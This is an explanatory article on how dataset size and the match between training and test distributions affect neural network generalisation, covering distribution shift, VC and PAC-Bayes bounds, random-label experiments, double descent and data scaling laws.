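# Data requirements for neural network generalisation: dataset size and the similarity of training and test data

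## Generalisation, training data and distribution shift: the basic terms

In machine learning, generalisation is the ability of a trained system to handle cases it was not trained on. For example, to build a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, developers collect thousands of photographs, have people label each one, and use the labelled examples to set the network's internal numbers. Since people have already labelled those photographs, the network is useful only if it also labels new ones correctly. That depends heavily on the number of training examples and on how closely the new photographs resemble them.

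### How a network learns from examples

Mathematically, the network is a function *f*. Its input *x* is the list of pixel values in a photograph, and its output is a score for each possible label *y*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a small example with grey images of two pixels by two and three labels (cat, chicken and dog). Each label's score is a weighted sum of the four pixel values plus a constant, so the network has twelve weights and three constants. These fifteen adjustable numbers are its parameters. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Deeper networks pass the results of one layer of sums to another layer, with a simple nonlinear operation in between. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without this operation, the stacked sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the extra layers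 would add nothing. Practical networks often have millions of parameters or more.

Training uses a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Classifiers usually train on a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. For a photograph of a dog, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

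Gradient descent is a procedure for lowering the loss. The computer takes a small batch of photographs, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with another batch. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is that label's predicted probability minus one. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 on a dog photograph, the slope is −0.7, so the next step raises the "dog" score. The upward push on the score gets weaker as the probability approaches one.

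A low loss on the training photographs is weak evidence that a network will do well on new ones. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares two students preparing for an exam, one who memorises the answers to past papers and one with a poor memory who picks up patterns and gets 90 per cent. The first student does better if the exam repeats old questions, but if the questions are new she may be unable to answer them, while the second may still get 90 per cent. To find out whether a network has memorised its training photographs or learned patterns that apply to new ones, developers set some labelled photographs aside before training and measure the finished network on those. These photographs are called held-out data, or a test set.

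### Risk, empirical risk and overfitting

Let *P* be the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples come. It gives a probability to every combination of photograph and label. The true risk of a network *f* is its expected loss under *P*:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and the formula amounts to the average loss over an endless stream of new examples from *P*. The empirical risk is the average over the sample *S* of *m* examples that the developers actually have:

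$$\hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) because it looks for the function with the lowest average loss on the sample. Developers want a low true risk, but they cannot calculate it because *P* is unknown, so they minimise the average loss on the sample instead.

The difference $R_P(f) - \hat{R}_S(f)$ is the generalisation gap. It is usually positive because training chooses parameters that make the loss small on these *m* examples, so the training error usually underestimates the true risk. Held-out data avoids this problem because the parameters are fixed before the test, so estimating the true risk is like estimating any average from a random sample. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, report that with 10,000 test images, the 95 per cent confidence interval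 for a classifier's accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. This holds only if the developers don't use the test set to make decisions about the network. If they try fifty versions and keep whichever scores best on the test set, they have started fitting the network to the test set as well.

Overfitting means fitting the sample more closely than the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points exactly, swinging up and down between them. The straight line misses most of them slightly but may well predict an eleventh far better. A flexible enough network can also fit its training data exactly, even when the labels were assigned at random, so a training error of zero does not indicate how well it will predict new cases.

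Such a network can still do well. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, deep networks can memorise arbitrary labels yet generalise well in practice, and the best ones often do much better on their training data than on held-out data. Developers want a low $R_P$, so the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents this. In underfitting, the opposite failure, the gap is small because a network too simple for the task gets both the old photographs and the new ones wrong.

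For a fixed network, more examples tend to narrow the gap, because a wrong rule that fits twenty photographs by luck will seldom fit twenty thousand. The network still has to extend a pattern to inputs it was never trained on, since even 100 million photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible one-megapixel images. Learning theory gives bounds on the gap in terms of *m* and the network's flexibility.

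All of this assumes that the training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Either part of this assumption can fail. If a thousand training photographs are video frames of the same six pets, the examples are not independent, and the network has much less to learn from than it would with a thousand independent photographs. Testing it on more frames of those six pets would make it look better than it is. If the training photographs come from a professional studio and the later ones from phones, the examples are not identically distributed. Zhao describes the assumption as an idealisation that makes it possible to distinguish the sample from the population. Some assumption of this kind is still necessary, because without one there is no reason to expect a sample to be informative about new cases.

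### Splitting the error when the distribution changes

Call the distribution of the later cases *Q*, the test distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between *P* and *Q*. The network's risk under *Q* then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f) = \underbrace{\hat{R}_S(f)}_{\text{training error}} + \underbrace{\left[R_P(f) - \hat{R}_S(f)\right]}_{\text{generalisation gap}} + \underbrace{\left[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\right]}_{\text{change from } P \text{ to } Q}$$

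The equation always holds, because everything on the right cancels except $R_Q(f)$. It is useful because the parts have different causes and different remedies. Suppose the network mislabels 1 per cent of its training photographs, 4 per cent of new photographs from the same source, and 15 per cent of the pictures users upload. Of those 15 percentage points, the training error contributes 1, the generalisation gap 3, and the change of distribution 11.

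More examples from *P* would help reduce the 3 points but might not reduce the 11. For language models, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates an in-distribution generalisation gap from an "extrapolation gap" caused by the mismatch between the two distributions. Here *x* is the text so far and *y* is the next token, a word or part of a word. In this account, a larger sample reduces the generalisation gap but leaves the extrapolation gap essentially unchanged, so performance levels off once the generalisation gap is negligible.

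The change in risk from *P* to *Q* depends on the network as well as on the distributions, and can be negative if the later cases are easier. Training on more data produces a different network, which may perform better or worse on *Q*, so increasing *m* does not automatically help with the shift. For example, another ten thousand photographs of pets on sofas would not necessarily improve performance on cartoons of pets. Adding cartoons to the training set might well help, but that changes *P* rather than only increasing *m*.

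An ordinary held-out test cannot detect the change either, because the held-out examples also come from *P*. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a real case in which a startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. It would have scored just as well on held-out samples from the same groups, but that score would not have shown whether it could distinguish older men with the disease from healthy men of the same age.

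The change can be as large as the loss allows. In an example from the same textbook, the photographs stay exactly as they were but the labels swap, so that every cat is now labelled a dog and every dog a cat. A network with no errors under *P* would then get every case wrong under *Q*, and no one could detect the swap from the photographs alone. Guarantees about $R_Q$ exist, but they all need some assumption about how *P* and *Q* are related.

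### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The usual assumptions start from the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which factors in two ways. Writing *p* and *q* for the probabilities under *P* and *Q*:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given input. In the other factorisation, $p(y)$ is how common each label is, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of inputs with that label. Each of the three standard kinds of shift changes one factor and keeps the other factor in the same factorisation fixed.

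| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ |
| Label shift | $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x) = p(x)$ |

Covariates are input features. Covariate shift occurs when the inputs change between training and testing but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same, as when a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to label cartoons of them. The pictures look different, but a drawing of a cat should still be labelled as a cat.

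Diagnosing influenza from a cough and fever can involve label shift, because the disease produces the same symptoms in July as in January but is much more common in January. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with influenza have both symptoms and 10 per cent of other patients do. If 5 per cent of all patients have influenza, a patient with both symptoms has it with a probability of about 30 per cent. If 30 per cent of all patients have it, that probability is about 77 per cent. The correct answer for the same symptoms has changed, although $p(x \mid y)$ has not, so a network that learned its probabilities in summer will miss cases in winter.

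Concept shift occurs when the labels change their meaning. In some parts of the United States "coke" means any soft drink, and elsewhere it means one brand. A system trained on café orders in one region would misread the same words in another. Definitions of the term differ slightly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines it as in the table, with the inputs unchanged, whereas Zhao does not require anything to stay fixed.

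A single change in the data can fit more than one of these definitions. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* classify a change from half dogs and half cats to 90 per cent dogs and 10 per cent cats as subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the groups that make up the data. It is also label shift if the dogs and cats themselves look the same as before. Real changes can also combine different kinds of shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics have found covariate shift and label shift individually insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a broader class of shift that arises when one follows the other.

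Covariate shift and label shift can be impossible to tell apart from the data alone. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes this point for settings where new cases arrive without labels. If a clinic sees more coughing patients this month, influenza may have become more common, or people with harmless coughs may have become quicker to see a doctor, and unlabelled records are consistent with both explanations. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests reasoning from causes instead. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption in diagnosis, while covariate shift is the natural assumption where the input causes the label. This advice is sensible, but it requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Zhao accordingly treats the names of the shifts as diagnostic language and warns that a method built for one of them works only if the part it assumes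 to be stable is stable.

### Why "out-of-distribution" is a matter of degree

Data drawn from *P* are in-distribution, and data drawn from a distribution that differs from *P* are out-of-distribution (OOD). Taken literally, this definition makes new data nearly always OOD, because any difference between the distributions counts, however small. For example, this year's photographs differ from last year's in cameras, fashions and weather. Recht and colleagues observe that it is hard in practice to argue that two distributions over data as complicated as images are exactly the same, because usually neither is precisely defined.

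It is hard to define precisely what counts as in-distribution. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) considers describing a system's operating conditions by a list of properties, such as a clear sky, an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, and a time at least twenty minutes from dusk or dawn. Somebody can always add another property, and it is never clear when the list is long enough. The cat and dog photographs raise the same problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) takes "in-distribution" for such a training set to cover the particular breeds, backgrounds, poses and lighting in it, and notes that the set can have holes, such as a missing breed. If the training set had greyhounds but no whippets, we can't properly say whether a photograph of a whippet is out-of-distribution until we specify which differences matter and how large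 they must be.

One response is to measure how far an image is from the reference data instead of classifying it as in or out of distribution. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) separates an image's semantic features (what kind of thing it shows) from its covariate features (how the thing appears). For each set of features, it measures the distance from the test image to the nearest image in the reference dataset. It then divides each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 combinations. A fox photographed on an ordinary lawn would be fairly distant on the semantic scale but close on the covariate scale, and a cartoon of a tabby would be the reverse. Calling both images "out-of-distribution" would obscure the fact that the network should give the tabby its usual label but has no correct label for the fox.

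The result also depends on whether a person or the network chooses the features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, but not necessarily features that separate animals from machines. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an aeroplane that happens to have the features distinguishing one animal from the other. The network may confidently label it a cat or a dog, even though it looks nothing like either to a person. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* ties the definition of in-distribution to the model's performance, so it depends on the training data, the network's architecture and the training procedure. On that definition, the same photograph can be in-distribution for one network and out-of-distribution for another.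 The drawback is that examining the data alone is then not enough to tell whether a photograph is in-distribution.

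## How many examples a guarantee requires when training and test data match

Take a network that has finished training, and *m* fresh labelled photographs from the training distribution *P*. Its error rate on those photographs will differ from its true error rate by luck, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. For any loss between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\left(\left|\hat{R}_S(f)-R_P(f)\right|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

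With *m* = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when *t* is about 0.0136. The measured error therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95 per cent probability. Recht and colleagues gave a margin of one point for the same number of photographs because they used the exact distribution of the number of mistakes, whereas Hoeffding's inequality covers any bounded loss. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many, or a million.

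The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network with a trillion parameters needs no larger test set than one with fifteen. The i.i.d. assumption means that the photographs have to come from *P*, or their average loss will converge to a number other than $R_P(f)$. They also have to be independent, or the random variation in their losses will not average out.

### Why choosing the function after seeing the data costs more

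Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before the data are collected, but training chooses a function because it does well on the data. Suppose a thousand networks guess at random between "cat" and "dog" on ten photographs. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one will. A network chosen for its perfect score would still be expected to get only half of any new photographs right.

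Let *H* be a finite hypothesis class, the set of all functions the training method could output, and call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. The union bound gives a sample size large enough that probably no bad function will look good on it.

1. A bad function labels one random photograph correctly with a probability below 1 − ε. This step requires the photograph to come from *P*.
2. It labels all *m* correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Multiplying the probabilities requires independence.
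3. The chance that at least one bad function labels all *m* correctly is at most the sum of their separate chances, so it is below |*H*|e^(−εm). This step needs no assumption about the data.

If that last quantity is to be at most δ, the sample must satisfy

$$m\ge\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in *H* that fits the whole sample has a true error of at most ε, whichever one the training method chooses.

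A network with one million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^32,000,000 different settings, so ln|*H*| is about 22.2 million. For 1 per cent error, the formula gives about 2.2 billion examples. Only about 300 of these are needed for 95 per cent confidence, and the rest are due to the size of *H*. If the network does not fit its training data perfectly, combining the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality can still guarantee a generalisation gap below 1 percentage point, but this requires about 111 billion examples.

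Counting all 32 bits probably overstates how much a network uses. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that language models can store 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. At 3.83 bits, the million-parameter network would need about 265 million examples instead of 2.2 billion. The counting argument justifies the lower figure only if the trained network can be encoded in that many bits.

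### The VC bound

Counting functions stops working when the parameters are real numbers, because *H* is then infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures *H* by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, since an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but with three points it can't include the outer two and leave out the middle one. Flat boundaries in a space of *n* measurements have VC dimension *n* + 1.

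Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that if some function in *H* labels everything correctly, then any function in *H* that fits the sample has a true error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

$$m\ge\max\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\ \frac{8\,d_{VC}}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

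where $d_{VC}$ is the VC dimension. For a flat boundary through 100 measurements and 1 per cent error, this comes to about 836,000 examples. The proof, in outline, runs as follows.

1. Suppose a function fits the sample but has a true error above ε. Imagine a second sample of *m* examples. The function will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on it. **This uses the i.i.d. assumption**, because the second sample has to consist of independent draws from the same *P*.
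2. Pool the two samples. Every way of dividing the 2*m* examples into a first and a second half was equally likely, so the chance that all the mistakes fell in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2). **This uses the i.i.d. assumption again**: if the halves came from different distributions, swapping examples between them would change the probabilities.
3. Apply the union bound to the labellings that *H* can produce on those 2*m* points. A result called Sauer's lemma limits their number. With a VC dimension of 3, for example, 100 points allow at most 166,751 labellings out of about 10^30. This is pure counting and involves no probability.
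4. Conclude that the function will do well on a new case. **The new case must also come from *P***, since step 1 defined the true error under *P*.

The theorem holds for every *P*, so developers need not know what the distribution is. They do need to know that it stays the same. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare the condition to testing a student only on the types of problem covered in class. (They also extend the theorem to some cases where the test distribution differs.)

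Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that, for the least favourable *P*, any learning method needs a number of examples at least proportional to $d_{VC}/\varepsilon$. A better proof could therefore reduce the number of examples the VC bound requires by only a constant and a logarithmic factor, unless it assumed more about the data.

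### What happens without assumptions about the target

The extreme case is a class that contains every possible function. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels of six. The other two can be labelled in four ways. If all four are equally plausible, any prediction for an unseen input is right half the time on average, whatever method produced it. This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, that no learning method beats guessing on unseen inputs when its accuracy is averaged over all possible targets. The VC bound is consistent with this, because the class of all functions on *N* inputs has VC dimension *N*, and the bound therefore requires more examples than there are inputs.

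Most of the targets in that average look like noise, whereas real labels have some regularity. For example, two nearly identical photographs usually show the same animal. But smoothness of this kind is too weak an assumption on its own, because of the curse of dimensionality. If each input is a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and a label is informative only about inputs in the same cell, 0.1 wide in each direction, then putting one example in every cell takes 10^d examples. That is 100 examples for two numbers and ten billion for ten. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels would need 10^784.

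The number of examples needed depends far more on what the learner can assume about the rule than on the number of measurements. Blumer and colleagues consider learning what counts as a "medium build" from men's weights and heights, assuming that the true rule is a range of weights combined with a range of heights. The learner takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. They show that (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples are enough, or about 1,750 men for 1 per cent error (ε = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). With 100 measurements instead of two, the bound is about 166,000 examples, compared with 10^100 cells.

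### Why these bounds do not account for real networks

A natural guess was that neural networks also work within a suitably limited class, perhaps because of their architecture or because of regularisation (extra steps in training that discourage complicated solutions). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones. They left the networks and training settings unchanged. These are their results without regularisation:

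| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and their accuracy on new images was the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*m* + *d* parameters can fit any labelling of *m* inputs, each consisting of *d* numbers, so even a network of modest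 size can memorise its dataset.

The VC bound cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels, because it depends on the class of functions and the size of the sample, which were the same for true and random labels. A valid bound must allow for the 90-point gap that occurred with random labels, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap for true ones. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument against Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels, and against uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks' effective class had been simple, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

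Regularisation helped the Inception network but does not explain most of its success. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised its test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. To guarantee the 14 per cent error that the network achieved without regularisation, the finite-class formula would require about 257 million images, roughly 5,000 times as many as it was trained on.

### Double descent

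The classical picture also predicts that, as parameters are added, test error falls while the model is too simple and rises once it starts fitting noise. In double descent, the error rises to a peak and then falls again. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show this by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. The peak comes where the number of coefficients equals the number of samples. The degree-nine polynomial from the previous section is at this peak, since it has ten coefficients and only one such polynomial passes through all ten points. A polynomial with a hundred coefficients can pass through the same points in infinitely many ways, some of them much smoother. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest coefficients. With the scaling Lavie and colleagues use, that solution relies mainly on low-degree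 terms and fits the noise with small contributions from the others.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels deliberately made wrong, both as networks grow and as training continues. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) keeps the number of parameters fixed and increases the number of examples instead. Test error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, so extra examples can make a model worse if they move it towards the peak.

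The practical importance of double descent is less clear. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the effect should disappear when developers stop training early, and it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. Double descent is good evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, but it shouldn't make most developers worry about collecting more data.

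### Bounds that depend on the learned function

One explanation for the random-label experiment is that training tends to find a simple function when one fits the data, but can still memorise noise when none does. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that neural networks, especially large transformers, are biased towards functions with short descriptions, and that real data tend to have short descriptions too. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because a bias towards simple functions helps only if the data have simple patterns. The bias has been proved for linear models, but is still partly a hypothesis for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that a bias towards small weights does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

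Margin and norm bounds are attempts to quantify such a preference. The margin is the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest. If margins are large and weights are small, slightly different networks give the same labels, so the effective number of functions is smaller than the parameter count suggests. But real networks often have large weights, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that norm bounds are therefore often vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than guessing. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects this approach to description length by proving, for one class of networks, that small weights imply a short description whatever the network's size.

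PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") have produced better numbers. Before seeing the data, give each function *f* a prior weight π(*f*), with the weights adding up to at most one. The union bound then works as before, except that it divides the permitted failure probability δ unequally and gives more of it to the favoured functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

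$$R_P(f)\le\hat{R}_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

If π puts all its weight on one function, the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed network. If π weights all functions in a finite class equally, it reduces to the finite-class bound. Compression bounds use π(*f*) = 2^(−L), where *L* is the length in bits of a code for the function, so ln(1/π(*f*)) is about 0.69*L*. The more general PAC-Bayes version covers networks chosen at random and replaces ln(1/π(*f*)) with a measure of how far the trained distribution over networks is from the prior π. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that this measure is also a code length.

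Unlike the VC bound, a compression bound can distinguish memorisation from learning. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information about them, so it cannot be compressed to much less than that. At that size, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 percentage points, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on true labels might compress to far less, which would give a smaller gap, but developers may not be able to compress it that far without making it much less accurate.

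### The tightest guarantees of 2025 and 2026

Guarantees for image classifiers can be informative, though they may be well above the measured error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) guarantees an error of at most 8.78 per cent for a network with 4.2 million parameters, whose measured error on 10,000 new images was 0.82 per cent. An older kind of PAC-Bayes bound, which grows with the number of parameters, gave 947 per cent for the same network. Other methods, such as the one in *Bound to Disagree* (2026), bound the error of a simpler substitute model and add an allowance for how often it disagrees with the network. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) makes the guarantee part of the loss, so that training lowers it directly.

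The tightest guarantees for language models concern fine-tuning, where developers adjust an existing model for a particular task. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. They trained only a few numbers per layer, rounded them coarsely and gave them one shared scale. Their smallest adjustment, to a model with eight billion parameters, took 80 bits in total. In the formula above, 80 bits add about 19 percentage points to the error bound with 792 examples, but only about 1 point with 300,567.

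Those are the sizes of the smallest and largest of the four datasets Lamb and colleagues used. On the largest, BeaverTails, they guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the model. Most of that is the judges' error on their training data. LoRA, the standard lightweight fine-tuning method, produced adjustments of at least 800,000 bits, and its guarantee was vacuous on every dataset. In exchange for its guarantee, the compact version had 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more test error on BeaverTails.

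Zhu and colleagues obtained similar results for a model with four billion parameters, trained by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. They first trained a large adjustment to the model, then taught a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny version kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The training sets ranged from about 439,000 to 2.5 million problems.

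These numbers are impressive, but they leave out the bits needed to describe the original model. The bound treats that model as part of the decoder, which is legitimate as long as the model does not depend on the examples used for the guarantee. The results therefore explain why a small adjustment to the model generalises, but not why the original model, with its billions of parameters, does.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) addresses that harder question using the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the i.i.d. formula does not apply. Treating whole documents as the examples would restore independence, but models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, and compressing them enough to obtain a guarantee severely degrades their performance. The paper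 instead bounds the average loss when each token is drawn afresh while the text before it stays the same. In a typical case with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2 (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11. The bounds also improve as the models grow, consistent with the experience that larger models generalise better. However, a guarantee about the next token in contexts from the training text is weaker than one about new documents.

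*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead bases its guarantee on the features active inside a model, and its results are much looser. For GPT-2 Small, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits per token, while the measured loss is 7.37 and random guessing gives 15.62.

A held-out test gives a tighter guarantee than any of these methods when there are labelled examples to spare. For the image classifier with 0.82 per cent measured error, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 10,000 test images guarantees a true error below about 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.78 per cent from the PAC-Bayes bound. Lamb and colleagues argue that their method is still worthwhile when labelled data are scarce, because it uses the same examples for training and for the guarantee, and because a held-out test does little to explain why a model generalises.

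None of this gives a formula for how many examples a large network needs in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in the field from worst-case guarantees to accurate predictions of the average case, including measured laws for how test error falls with more data. That seems the right response to the evidence, since the worst case includes datasets with random labels, which developers rarely train on.

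## How error falls as the dataset grows

To measure how test error depends on the amount of data, researchers train networks on increasingly large samples of one dataset and test them all on the same held-out examples. Over a wide range, the results usually lie close to a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error that more data can remove by the same fraction. Researchers call a formula fitted to such results a data scaling law. It is not a guarantee, because the trend could stop outside the measured range, but it describes real networks far more closely than the worst-case bounds do.

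### The three terms of the law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known version. For a language model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the expected loss is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so a predictor that knew the true probability of every next token would still often be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69 nats per token. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\alpha_D}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Collecting more data reduces only $B/D^{\alpha_D}$.

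Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the final losses of over 400 models, which had 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Every batch was new to the model, so the training loss was also a fair estimate of the loss on new text from the same source.

### How the measurements developed

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found that error falls as a power law of dataset size in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, took samples that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best network size for each sample. With fewer than about 25 images per class, ImageNet classifiers did little better than guessing. With more images, their error fell as a power law. Error should eventually level off, partly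 because some labels are wrong, but it did not do so in any of the real tasks. Changing the architecture moved the whole curve up or down but did not change the exponent, which was about 0.066 for word-level language models with two layers, four layers and a quite different recurrent design.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data were the only limit, the test loss followed

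$$L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Under the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it gives a loss of zero for unlimited data, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curve would have to flatten eventually, although they saw no sign of it.

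Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers with ten times more computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so measurements taken partway through a run understated how useful smaller amounts of data were. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same amount of computing but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

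Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation to scale model and data together has held up better than their fitted numbers. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that the original confidence intervals were narrow enough to require over 600,000 training runs. Refitting the formula to the reconstructed data changes the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.37, a figure given in *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026). The recommendation still held after this correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, shows that the choice of formula and fitting method can significantly change a study's conclusions.

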